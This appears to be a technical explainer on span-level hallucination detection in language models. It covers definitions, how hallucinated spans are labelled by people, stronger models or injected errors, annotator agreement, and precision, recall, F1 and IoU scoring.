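# Span-level hallucination detection and ways to reduce hallucination in language models

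## What a hallucinated span is, and what marking it adds to a verdict on the whole answer

A hallucination is content in a language model's answer that is false, or that the available evidence contradicts or does not support. An answer that contains one is often mostly right. Span-level hallucination detection marks where the hallucinated words start and end, while older methods give a single verdict on a sentence or the whole answer. Developers use the marked words to warn readers, correct the text and train better models. Other methods try to prevent hallucination, for instance by fetching documents for the model to answer from or training it to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

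Suppose a model receives this evidence: "The clinic opened in 2014. It has 120 beds." It answers: "The clinic opened in 2012 and has 120 beds. It is widely praised by patients." The span "2012" conflicts with the evidence, and the span "widely praised by patients" is about something the evidence doesn't cover. These two unsupported spans make up 5 of the answer's 15 words.

### Why fluent text can be unsupported

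A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token from the text so far, adds it to that text, and repeats until the answer is complete (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*). Many different years would fit fluently after "The clinic opened in". Evidence for "2014" in the prompt makes that year more probable, but no step checks the chosen year against the evidence. If the model writes "2012" instead, the rest of the answer builds on that date.

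The way models learn adds to the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses fluent text with no labels for true and false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none, so no amount of other text helps to predict it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a bound. Any language model can double as a classifier of statements: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Test that classifier on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and write err_iiv for the share it gets wrong. The share of errors in the text the model itself generates is then at least

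2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements relative to the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also generate wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. The result does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues blame its survival through later training on benchmarks that give no credit for that reply.

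That argument is mainly about facts a model has to recall. Supplying the facts reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied material, and human labellers found at least one hallucinated span in 43.1% of them. The models date from 2023, so this figure is a poor guide to current ones. Rates also varied widely between the models. On 989 questions, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 answers and the small Llama-2-7B in 510.

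### Two distinctions behind every label

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied evidence, and factuality is agreement with the world. An answer can have either one without the other. If the clinic opened in 2012 but the evidence misprints the year as 2014, then "2012" is unfaithful but factual, while "2014" is faithful but false.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) described a model that summarised an article on the London mayoral election and added that it was the 2016 election, which was true but not in the article. In summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the additions from outside the source were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still argued for accepting additions that are true and improve the summary. Niu and colleagues were stricter about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents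 and places them in the model's input. They labelled unmentioned but possibly true details as hallucinations, because models often get such details wrong, and gave them an extra mark so that users with a looser standard can discount them.

The other distinction is between contradiction ("2012") and unsupported addition ("widely praised by patients"). Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but papers define the terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document, as when a model combined a name and an office from the article to call Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, narrow intrinsic hallucination to contradiction of the source, and stress that an extrinsic addition may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements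 that contradict the training data or external reality, which is closer to a failure of factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says this overlap between the two pairs of terms makes it harder to compare hallucination rates across papers.

Definitions disagree most about unsupported additions, which were considerably more common than contradictions in RAGTruth. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every claim be labeled true, false or unknown relative to a stated reference, and that an answer count as hallucinated only if at least one claim is false. Under that definition, "2012" is enough to make the clinic answer hallucinated. The sentence about praise, taken alone, would probably count as unknown, unless the reference includes a rule that the evidence is complete. Maynez and colleagues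 and Niu and colleagues would both mark that sentence, and a detector trained on such labels learns to do the same.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, perhaps 2012" would not qualify. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

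### Units of judgement

Once the definition is settled, we still have to choose how much text each verdict covers. The clinic answer looks quite different depending on that choice.

| Unit | What the clinic answer contains | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | One answer | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence | Two sentences | 2 of 2 |
| Atomic claim | "The clinic opened in 2012." "The clinic has 120 beds." "Patients widely praise the clinic." | 2 of 3 |
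| Entity (name, date or quantity) | "2012", "120 beds" | 1 of 2 |
| Token (here, one per word) | 15 words | 5 of 15 |
| Span | "2012", characters 21 to 25; "widely praised by patients", characters 50 to 76 | 2 spans |

(Character positions count from zero, and the second number is the position just after the span.)

The sentence-level verdict marks the whole first sentence as wrong, although eight of its nine words are fine. Mixed sentences like this are common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT combined supported and unsupported facts. They instead split text into atomic claims, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share of claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. The clinic answer would get one third. Entity labels are finer still, but they miss the phrase about praise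 because it contains no name, date or quantity.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines detection as giving every token a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a likelier hallucination. A threshold turns the scores into labels. Tokens depend on the model, since one tokenizer may keep "2012" whole and another may split it into "201" and "2", which is a reason to store spans as character positions. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that on RAGTruth the first hallucinated token of a span is far easier to detect than the later ones. This seems natural, because later tokens can be predictable from the earlier ones, as "patients" is after "widely praised by".

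Begin/inside/outside tagging, a convention long used in software that finds names in text, can turn token labels back into spans. The first token of a span gets B, each further token of the same span gets I, and everything else gets O. In the clinic answer, "2012" gets B, "widely" gets B, "praised by patients" gets I three times, and the other ten words get O. The B matters only when two spans touch. If the answer had read "opened in 2012 under Dr Hale", the wrong year and the invented doctor would be separate but adjacent errors, and without a B on "under" they would merge into one span. Many detectors leave out the B despite that risk. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition on finding hallucinated spans, uses only two labels, for tokens inside and outside a hallucination.

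### Converting between units

Span labels can be converted into labels for tokens, sentences and whole answers. A token or sentence counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span, which is the rule Huang and Lane (2026) use in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that pools span-labelled datasets. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked span. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this answer-level rule to RAGTruth, and acknowledges that the type and severity of each span go unused.

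A verdict on the whole answer can lose a lot of information. In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, where models describe a business from structured records, 68.6% of answers contain a hallucinated span. In the test portion of that task, Huang and Lane put the share of hallucinated words at about 4%.

A verdict on the whole answer determines the label of every word only when it finds no hallucination. A verdict of "hallucinated" on the 15-word clinic answer is consistent with 32,767 different sets of hallucinated words, and knowing that both sentences contain hallucinations only reduces that number to 32,193.

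Atomic claims fit this scheme poorly because they are rewritten sentences, not pieces of the answer. "The clinic has 120 beds" is not a continuous string in the clinic answer, where the subject is at the start of the sentence and the verb comes after "and". The claim about praise replaces "It" with "the clinic". To let readers highlight a fact and see its source, *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) has to align each rewritten claim with the answer, sometimes with several separate fragments. Even a correct alignment does not show which words are wrong. The claim "The clinic opened in 2012" is false as a whole, although only its last word needs changing.

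Several repairs exist, but all are imperfect. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), from the same competition, prompts a language model to map each false fact to the words that expressed it. It also tries a second method, which compares the answer with a corrected version and marks every word that the correction deletes or replaces. If the correction to the clinic answer changed the year and dropped the second sentence, this method would mark seven words instead of the correct five, because it would include "It is". *BALTO* (2026), a training method that needs token labels, searches the answer for an exact match to the wrong passage, then for a match that ignores formatting, spacing and punctuation. When it cannot isolate the smallest wrong part, it marks the entire claim.

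### How span labels developed

Work on finer labels began before chatbots. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had people mark unsupported spans in news summaries. The same year, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues introduced a prediction task in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, where each word of a summary or translation is labeled 0 if faithful to the input and 1 if hallucinated. *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced HADES, a dataset of about 11,000 altered Wikipedia passages. A detector must judge a highlighted phrase without a reference text, using either the full passage or only the preceding words, as it would during generation. In 2024, RAGTruth provided span labels for answers that large language models had written from supplied material.

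The early labels were often coarse. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) notes that Maynez and colleagues' annotators often marked an entire summary when it missed the document's meaning. In Huang and Lane's figures, 46.6% of words count as hallucinated in the summaries that Zhou and colleagues adapted from that work, against 3.0% in RAGTruth's summaries. The coarse labels probably explain part of this gap, but the summaries also came from different models. Marking individual words helps little when nearly half of them are hallucinated, but it matters far more at 3%, which is closer to the situation with later models.

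### What the finer unit is good for, and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of marking spans is that an editor, human or automatic, can fix the errors and keep the correct text. The editor can change "2012" to "2014" and cut the sentence about praise, and the reader still learns about the 120 beds. A program that rejects the whole answer loses that information. Marking spans also saves effort for readers who check facts themselves. Hirsch and colleagues observe that when a citation covers a whole sentence, someone who doubts one detail must read the full sentence and all its sources.

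Marking spans can also help with training. Zhou and colleagues trained a Chinese–English translation model partly on another model's output, which contained hallucinations. After ordinary training, their detector flagged 10.00% of the tokens in the model's translations. Discarding whole training examples that the model found improbable reduced this to 8.26%. Keeping every example but ignoring the flagged tokens reduced it to 6.37% and slightly improved the translations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing tokens instead of whole examples, because the first method selects by probability and the second by predicted hallucination. The score also comes from the same detector that guided the training. Still, the result supports the idea that mostly good examples are worth keeping.

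People find it harder to agree on spans than on whole answers. Two RAGTruth annotators gave matching verdicts on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans. Zhou and colleagues report a similar drop for translations, with Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, falling from about 0.67 for sentences to 0.56 for tokens. Part of the difficulty is deciding where a span should start and end. One careful annotator might mark "widely praised by patients" and another "is widely praised", and neither is clearly wrong. Spans also cannot record omissions, because a missing fact leaves no words to mark.

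An answer-level verdict is the better choice when the only possible action is to block an answer, regenerate it or send it to a human, because the location of the error doesn't affect that action. It is also the better choice for a one-fact reply such as a date, where the span is the whole answer, and for a rough comparison of how often different models hallucinate. Span labels are worth the extra work when answers are long and mostly right, and when someone or something will act on the marked words.

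## Labelling hallucinated spans

Training or testing a span detector requires a set of answers with the hallucinated words already marked. These marks are the gold labels, and any text they don't cover counts as correct. A detector trained on them learns to reproduce their patterns, including their mistakes, and a score measured against them is only as reliable as the labels. The labels can come from people, from a stronger language model, or from a program that inserts errors into correct answers and records their locations. In each case, someone first has to decide what counts as evidence and how much text to mark.

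### Fixing the evidence

Annotators should see exactly the text the detector will receive. If they search for evidence themselves, one may find a page that confirms a detail while another finds nothing, and their labels will differ for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Incomplete evidence makes correct details look invented. For example, correct code often calls a function defined outside the excerpt supplied as evidence, and a detector can't distinguish that function from an invented one. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, addressed this problem while building a benchmark that includes programming tasks. They looked up the missing definitions in the repository as it stood at the time, retrieved documentation for outside libraries, and added both to the evidence.

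Annotators also need a rule for empty fields. Some business records in RAGTruth have no value for a feature, and some models wrote that the business lacked that feature. Niu and colleagues labelled this as hallucination because the records normally use "False" or "No" when a business lacks a feature. They marked these spans separately so that users can treat them differently.

The hardest statements to label are those that may well be true but aren't in the evidence. RAGTruth marks and flags them. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach for SHEEP, a dataset of answers to questions about images, where the image is the evidence. Under its guideline, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Annotators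 ignore hedges such as "it looks like" and judge the claim itself.

Even with such examples, the distinction is hard to apply consistently. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, reviewed SHEEP's labels before training detectors on them and found that annotators had marked some correct inferences about where a photograph was taken as hallucinations. Marking doubtful cases with a flag seems safer than leaving them unmarked, since later users can drop flagged spans but can't recover unmarked ones.

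### Minimal or broad spans

To limit disagreement over where a span starts and ends, Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark only the minimum number of characters that must be edited or deleted to correct the answer, to prefer content words to function words, and to avoid whole sentences. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a dataset of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked for "minimal but complete" spans, which contain enough text to identify the error but no unrelated correct content. In one of their examples, the answer names the right chapter of the Qur'an but gives verse 29 instead of 77, and the span is just "29".

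RAGTruth's spans can be much broader. In one example about when to have an ultrasound, the evidence gives a recommended range of 20 to 32 weeks for a 3D scan, and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model mixed these up and suggested an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The gold span covers all eleven quoted words.

A minimal span would be shorter, but two different spans would qualify. An editor could change the numbers to 24 and 30, or keep the numbers and delete "for the best pictures". Two annotators who both follow the minimal rule could therefore mark spans that don't overlap at all. The broad span covers both edits, but it also includes words like "weeks of pregnancy" that neither edit would change.

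Minimal spans are the better choice when a program will rewrite the marked text, because every extra word in a span is a correct word at risk. Broad spans may suit a human reader better, since a highlighted "20" explains little by itself. Whichever a team prefers, the word "minimal" settles too few cases, and the guideline needs worked examples. Bekhouche and colleagues provide rulings for several awkward ones:

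- If the main answer is right but the supporting quotation is wrong, annotators mark only the quotation.
- Two independent errors get two spans, each with its own explanation.
- A date in the Islamic calendar is acceptable if it refers to the same event as the Gregorian date in the reference answer.
- Annotators mark the entire answer only if it is unusable or irrelevant to the question.

Requiring annotators to explain why a span is wrong and give the correct fact discourages them from marking text on a vague suspicion. It also lets reviewers check their reasoning.

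### Labels from people

A team first has to choose which answers to label. A random sample reflects how the model behaves, but annotators may spend most of their effort on answers without errors. In SHEEP's random sample, most annotations contain no span at all. Mickus and colleagues also tried using Gemma 3 27B to choose answers that seemed to contain particular kinds of error. This produced more spans per answer, but annotators found nothing in many of the answers it flagged. On the random sample, it missed many hallucinations that annotators found. A dataset selected in this way will underrepresent the hallucinations that the selecting model misses.

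RAGTruth avoids this problem by labelling every answer its six models gave to 2,965 inputs. These comprise 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 business records and 943 news articles. Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and paid them $25 an hour. Each annotator saw the evidence and all six answers on one page, marked the hallucinated spans, and put each span in one of four categories:

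| Category | Meaning | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Plainly contradicts the evidence | "opened in 2012" |
| Subtle conflict | Shifts the meaning through a word with other implications | "shut down", where the evidence has "paused admissions" |
| Evident baseless information | Adds an invented detail | "under Dr Hale" |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference or sentiment | "widely praised by patients" |

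Two annotators labelled every answer independently, and answers on which their labels differed considerably received a third review. The dataset contains only the final 14,289 spans, so users can't tell which ones the annotators disagreed on.

Mu-SHROOM, the dataset for the 2025 competition that *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* entered, contains answers from 38 models and covers 14 languages. Several annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each answer. Each character has a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a hard label if more than half of them did.

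Suppose three people mark the second sentence of the clinic answer. One marks "widely praised by patients", another marks "is widely praised", and the third considers the sentence harmless filler and marks nothing. The soft label is two thirds for "widely praised" and one third for "is" and "by patients". The hard label, set by majority vote, covers only "widely praised", a span that none of the three chose. Because a majority vote can produce spans that no annotator marked, there is good reason to publish the individual annotations as well.

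SHEEP contains 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese, each with three independent annotations. Mickus and colleagues recruited about twelve people per language, mostly university students, and gave them a briefing session and practice items. Each then labelled around 1,250 answers over a month for about €15 an hour. Even with this preparation, the annotators disagreed a great deal. SHEEP supplied the data for SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition on hallucinated spans in answers about images. In that data, Ehsan and colleagues found that 80 to 86% of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators.

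A French example from Mickus and colleagues shows how this can happen. A model asked about a black sheep replied that it was grazing, as its lowered head showed. One annotator marked four separate pieces of the answer, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked all 168 characters. All three clearly thought the answer was wrong, but they agreed on only 74 characters. Ehsan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to cases like this, where a false statement comes with a description that fits it. Some annotators mark the description and others don't.

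Some of this disagreement has causes other than carelessness. Ehsan and colleagues had five models mark the same answers and compared their marks with the annotators'. The annotators tended to agree where the models did. On average, 0.11 annotators marked a character that no model flagged, and 2.07 marked a character that all five flagged. Some resemblance is unsurprising because four of the five models had trained on this dataset's labels, but the result suggests that soft labels contain real information about how clear an error is.

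### Why agreement figures differ so much

The usual measure of agreement on spans is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both people marked divided by the number that either marked. In the clinic answer, "widely praised by patients" and "is widely praised" share 14 of 29 characters, for an IoU of 0.48. Differences over boundaries lower the IoU most when spans are short. If one person marks "2012" and another marks "opened in 2012", the IoU is 0.29, although they have found the same error.

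Published figures range from poor to excellent.

| Dataset | Labels compared | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|
| SHEEP | Pairs among three independent annotators | Mean IoU 0.35 (English) to 0.43 (Italian and Chinese) |
| Mu-SHROOM, English validation set | A second team's labels and the official ones | Mean IoU 0.43 |
| PsiloQA, 100 English answers | Pairs among three annotators | Mean IoU 0.77 |
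| RAGTruth | Two independent annotators | 78.8% of spans consistent |
| HalluTruthQA-4K | An expert's labels and a reviewer's | IoU 0.83 |

HalluTruthQA-4K has the highest IoU, 0.83, but this figure measures something different from the others. One expert for each subject area marked the spans, and two trained research assistants who had not helped mark them then reviewed the experts' records, including the span boundaries. Bekhouche and colleagues describe a check of existing labels and do not suggest that the assistants marked the answers afresh. A reviewer will usually leave a reasonable span alone, even if they would have drawn it differently. The 0.83 is therefore good evidence that the assistants found the experts' spans acceptable, but it probably overstates how closely two people would match if both started from unmarked text.

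Agreement was much lower on Mu-SHROOM. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports that team members labelled the English validation set from scratch, and their individual IoU with the official labels ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. The paper suggests this was because the team didn't have the exact reference texts and because its guidelines may have differed from the official ones. The first explanation fits one of the paper's experiments, in which GPT-4o-mini reached an IoU of 0.41 on the same answers without retrieved text and 0.55 with it.

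The team's members also agreed poorly with one another, so a mismatch with the official guideline can't be the only cause of disagreement. They therefore devised MaxIoU, which compares a detector's output with the one annotator's labels it matches best. This avoids penalizing a detector for boundaries that a human also chose, but it also rewards a detector for matching a mistake that only one annotator made.

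The team's best system reached 0.57 on this set, which was closer to the official labels than the team's own members came. The team concludes that prompting a model with good context gives "better-than-human accuracy". That goes too far, because the comparison measures only agreement with the official labels. The team had also tuned its prompts against those labels, while its members worked without the exact reference texts.

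Agreement also depends on the material being annotated, even when the guideline and the annotators stay the same. In SHEEP, mean IoU was 0.45 for InternVL3's answers and 0.32 for Qwen3-VL's. Ehsan and colleagues attribute lower agreement in English to the longer English answers. Mickus and colleagues also had people write wrong answers on purpose. Annotators' agreement beyond chance on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.57 for these answers, compared with 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers. The writers were told to include a single type of error and to make it discoverable from the image. Most of PsiloQA's answers contain only one short wrong span, which makes them similarly easy to mark and probably explains much of the dataset's high agreement.

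Agreement figures also depend on how they are averaged. In SHEEP, only one annotator marked at least 80% of the hallucinated characters, yet the mean IoU is around 0.4. If all three annotators marked 20% of these characters and only one marked each of the rest, the IoU pooled over all pairs and all characters would be 0.27. The mean over answers can be higher because it gives each answer equal weight, while a few long, disputed spans can dominate a count of characters. The worst tenth of SHEEP's answers contain more than half of the marked characters. Agreement also depends on whether two people who mark nothing count as agreeing perfectly, so a figure means little without a description of how it was calculated.

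### Labels from a stronger model

Human labels are slow to collect, and few teams can afford them in many languages. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, replaced the annotators with OpenAI's GPT-4o to build PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 labelled answers in 14 languages. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads a passage from Wikipedia and writes three questions of varying difficulty, each with a reference answer.
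2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without seeing the passage. They have to rely on memory, so they often get facts wrong.
3. GPT-4o receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It copies out the model's answer and puts tags around each stretch that conflicts with the passage or the reference.

The last stage is easier than detecting hallucinations in general, because the labelling model already has the right answer. If the passage gives 2014 as the year the clinic opened, and a model answers "It opened in 2012", GPT-4o only has to compare the two. That gives some reason to trust the labels, even though the labelling model might have got the year wrong without the passage.

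A model can make mistakes when copying an answer and adding tags, so Rykov and colleagues added automatic filters. They discarded an example if an opening tag had no matching closing tag, if a span was empty, or if removing the tags didn't give back the original answer exactly. This last check matters because a model may correct the text while copying it, and the positions of the spans would then be wrong. Another model removed subjective questions, questions that made no sense without the passage, and answers in which the model declined to reply. Together, the filters removed 6,575 examples.

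To test GPT-4o's labels, three people with master's degrees marked 100 randomly chosen English answers, following the same instruction it had. The mean IoU between two people's marks was 76.8%. GPT-4o's spans had an IoU of 71.0% with the combined human marks, which include every character that at least one person marked. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since combining three people's marks tends to produce longer spans than any one person would mark, but they suggest that GPT-4o came fairly close to human performance.

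However, the test covers only a small part of the dataset. Rykov and colleagues put the margin of error for a sample of 100 at up to 9.8 percentage points, and they didn't repeat the test in the other 13 languages. The test is also a weak check for errors in the reference answers, which GPT-4o wrote too. A wrong reference could lead GPT-4o to mark a correct answer as hallucinated.

Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labelling cost $535, or less than one cent per example. Labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost much more, roughly $3,000 by their estimate, or about 50 cents per answer.

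The method also determines what kind of hallucination the dataset contains. Models that answer from memory get dates and names wrong. A model given the evidence may instead combine two passages wrongly, as in the ultrasound example, or add a plausible detail. PsiloQA should have fewer errors of the second kind. It also has far more wrong answers than one would expect in normal use. About 50,000 examples contain exactly one hallucinated span, and only about 14,000 contain none. A detector trained on it may learn to predict an error in almost every answer.

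### Planting errors in correct answers

Injection creates labelled errors by taking an answer known to be correct, replacing a small piece with something wrong, and recording the position of the replacement. Annotators don't have to search a model's answer for errors or disagree about where each one starts and ends.

Kovács and colleagues built 74,285 examples this way, about half of them with errors. The sources include code, the output of developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. For code, the correct answers come from real fixes to problems reported on GitHub. A language model proposes each error by giving the original string, its replacement and a category. A separate program then makes the replacement, so the model cannot alter the rest of the answer. If the replacement puts an invented function name into a line of code, the label covers only that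 name.

The program rejects a proposed change in several situations. Take the correct answer "The clinic opened in 2014 and has 120 beds."

- The original string must occur exactly once. A proposal to replace "20" fails, because "20" is part of both "2014" and "120".
- The change must alter something, and the new span mustn't cover too much of the answer.
- An invented name mustn't already occur in the evidence, because it might then refer to something real.
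- The new text mustn't contain hints like "incorrect", which a detector could learn to spot without consulting the evidence.

Roughly half of the attempted changes to code pass these checks. Kovács and colleagues accept losing the rest to get cleaner labels, and the filtering takes little human effort because a program does it.

They also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015. Another language model first flagged possible problems, and the flagged cases were then judged again, blind. The researchers made the final decisions using the original code, without relying on the injecting model's intended change. Of 44 disputed hallucinations, they upheld 41 and dropped three that matched the original code. They removed 23 invalid spans and reclassified five examples as free of errors.

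They also tightened 235 span boundaries. The erroneous half of the test set has just under two spans per example, so this affects roughly one span in eight. A span whose position is recorded exactly can still include correct words. If the injecting model replaces "opened in 2014" with "opened in 2012", the program records all three words, though only one is wrong. The review described here covers only the code test set, so similarly wide boundaries probably remain in the 16,319 code examples meant for training. It may also have missed faults that the first model failed to flag.

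A more basic objection is that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves. This was one reason Niu and colleagues labelled natural answers in RAGTruth, and it was why Rykov and colleagues wanted real hallucinations. One likely difference is in the text that follows an error. A model that has written "2012" instead of "2014" may go on to say that the clinic celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2022. If a program changes only the year in a correct answer, a later mention of the anniversary will still fit 2014. A detector trained on planted errors could then learn to look for contradictions within the answer and miss natural errors, where the rest of the text agrees with the mistake.

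SHEEP's deliberately wrong answers offer some indirect evidence on this point, although people wrote them from scratch. Mickus and colleagues asked ten models to classify answers by type of hallucination in four languages. Models that did well on the human-written answers also tended to do well on natural ones, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92 depending on which model produced the natural answers. These were as high as the correlations between scores on different models' answers, so invented errors may be good enough for ranking detectors.

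Test sets with invented errors look less suitable for predicting how many errors a detector will find. A detector that uses a model's internal signals caught 84.6% of the hallucinated tokens in human-written answers, but only 67.2% in randomly selected model answers. Errors that people invent for a test are probably more conspicuous than natural ones. The same may be true of errors that a language model plants, so scores on either kind of test set may overstate how many natural errors a detector will find.

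### Choosing a source and spotting bad labels

For a test set, human labels on natural answers are hard to replace, because they are the only one of the three kinds that covers mistakes a model really makes and has a person decide what is wrong. At 50 cents per answer, the rate that Rykov and colleagues estimate for RAGTruth, labelling 500 answers would cost about $250. Writing a guideline and training annotators would probably cost more. If the budget allows, three independent annotations per answer are worth having, because they show which errors are clear and which are debatable.

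Training sets need many more examples, so labels from a stronger model make sense, as long as the model has a reliable reference to compare with and people check a sample in every language. For difficult technical material, where even experts would need a long time to find an error, injecting errors has an advantage because the correct answer is known from the start. It also lets a team produce as many examples of rare errors as it needs. Teams can also combine these sources. Kovács and colleagues added RAGTruth and PsiloQA to their injected examples so that their detectors would also learn from natural errors.

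A short program can easily find some labelling faults. Extracting each span from its answer using the stored positions should give readable words. If the clinic answer yields "012 a" instead of "2012", the positions have shifted, perhaps because someone edited the text after labelling. The program can also check span lengths. The median span in HalluTruthQA-4K has six words, and most spans in PsiloQA have fewer than five, so a dataset in which most spans are whole sentences probably has a lot of correct text marked as wrong. Marked names and numbers that appear word for word in the evidence should be rechecked, though some will be real errors that attach the right number to the wrong thing.

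Other faults show up only when someone reads the labelled examples. The cases where a detector and the labels disagree most strongly are a good place to start, because the detector is sometimes right. Huang and Lane found that some of the spans detectors seemed to miss in SHAM-Bench were the result of bad labels. It also helps to have a new annotator mark a sample without seeing the existing labels, and then to sort the differences by cause. If they are mostly about span boundaries, the guideline needs more examples. If they are about whether a statement is supported at all, the annotators may have been working from different evidence.

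Unmarked answers need checking too, because a missing mark can mean that the annotator either found no error or skipped the answer. Mickus and colleagues avoided this confusion by having annotators type "No hallucination" in a comment box whenever they found nothing to mark.

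## Scoring a span detector

To score a detector, a program compares the set of positions the detector marked in the answer, D, with the set marked in the gold labels, G. Positions can be counted in characters, words or tokens. D ∩ G is the set of positions in both D and G, D ∪ G is the set of positions in at least one of them, and |X| is the number of positions in a set X.

- Precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|, the share of the marked text that is hallucinated.
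- Recall = |D ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the hallucinated text that the detector marked.
- Span-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|, the same overlap measure used for agreement between annotators.

Niu and colleagues score detectors on RAGTruth by precision, recall and F1 over characters, and *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) treats these as the dataset's official metrics. None of these metrics counts correct text that the detector left unmarked. This omission is deliberate because hallucinated words are rare. If they make up 4% of the text, a detector that marks nothing still classifies 96% of the words correctly.

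### The clinic answer, scored

The gold labels for the clinic answer cover 5 of its 15 words, "2012" and "widely praised by patients". Suppose a detector marks "opened in 2012". One of those three words is in the gold set, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/5, and F1 is 0.25. The two sets together cover 7 words, so the IoU is 1/7.

| Marked text | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | F1 in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
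| "opened in 2012" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| "2012" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| "widely praised by patients" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The whole answer | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Finding only the wrong year gives an F1 of 0.33, and finding only the phrase about praise gives 0.89. A patient or an editor would probably care more about the year, but overlap scores weight each error by its length. Marking the whole answer also scores higher than marking only the wrong year, but only because a third of the answer is hallucinated. If 4% of the text were hallucinated, marking everything would give an F1 of about 0.08.

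Scoring by character exaggerates differences in span length. If the gold span is the single digit "5" and a detector marks "5 patients", F1 is 0.67 when counted in words and 0.18 when counted in characters. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, convert RAGTruth's character labels to tokens for this reason. Token scores, however, depend on the tokenizer. Published tables sometimes mix the two units. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, define their metric over character positions, but their results table includes token-level scores copied from Ogasa and Arase. A gap of a few points in such a table may come from the difference in units.

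### F1 against IoU

For a single answer, F1 and IoU carry the same information. Write t for the number of positions in both sets, and e for the number in only one of them. Then IoU = t / (t + e) and F1 = 2t / (2t + e), which gives

F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 1/7 gives an F1 of (2/7) / (8/7), or 0.25, as in the table. The detector with the higher IoU on an answer also has the higher F1. Huang and Lane use this relation to argue that the two metrics should rank detectors similarly.

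IoU and F1 always rank two detectors the same way on a single answer, but the rankings can differ when a scorer averages over several answers. Suppose detector A has IoUs of 1 and 0 on two answers, and detector B has 0.45 on both. A has the higher mean IoU, 0.50 to 0.45. But B has the higher mean F1, 0.62 to 0.50, because converting IoU to F1 leaves A's scores at 1 and 0 and raises each of B's to 0.62. The conversion raises every score between 0 and 1, by up to 0.17 when the IoU is about 0.41. Mean F1 therefore gives more credit than mean IoU to a detector that often finds an error but gets its boundaries wrong.

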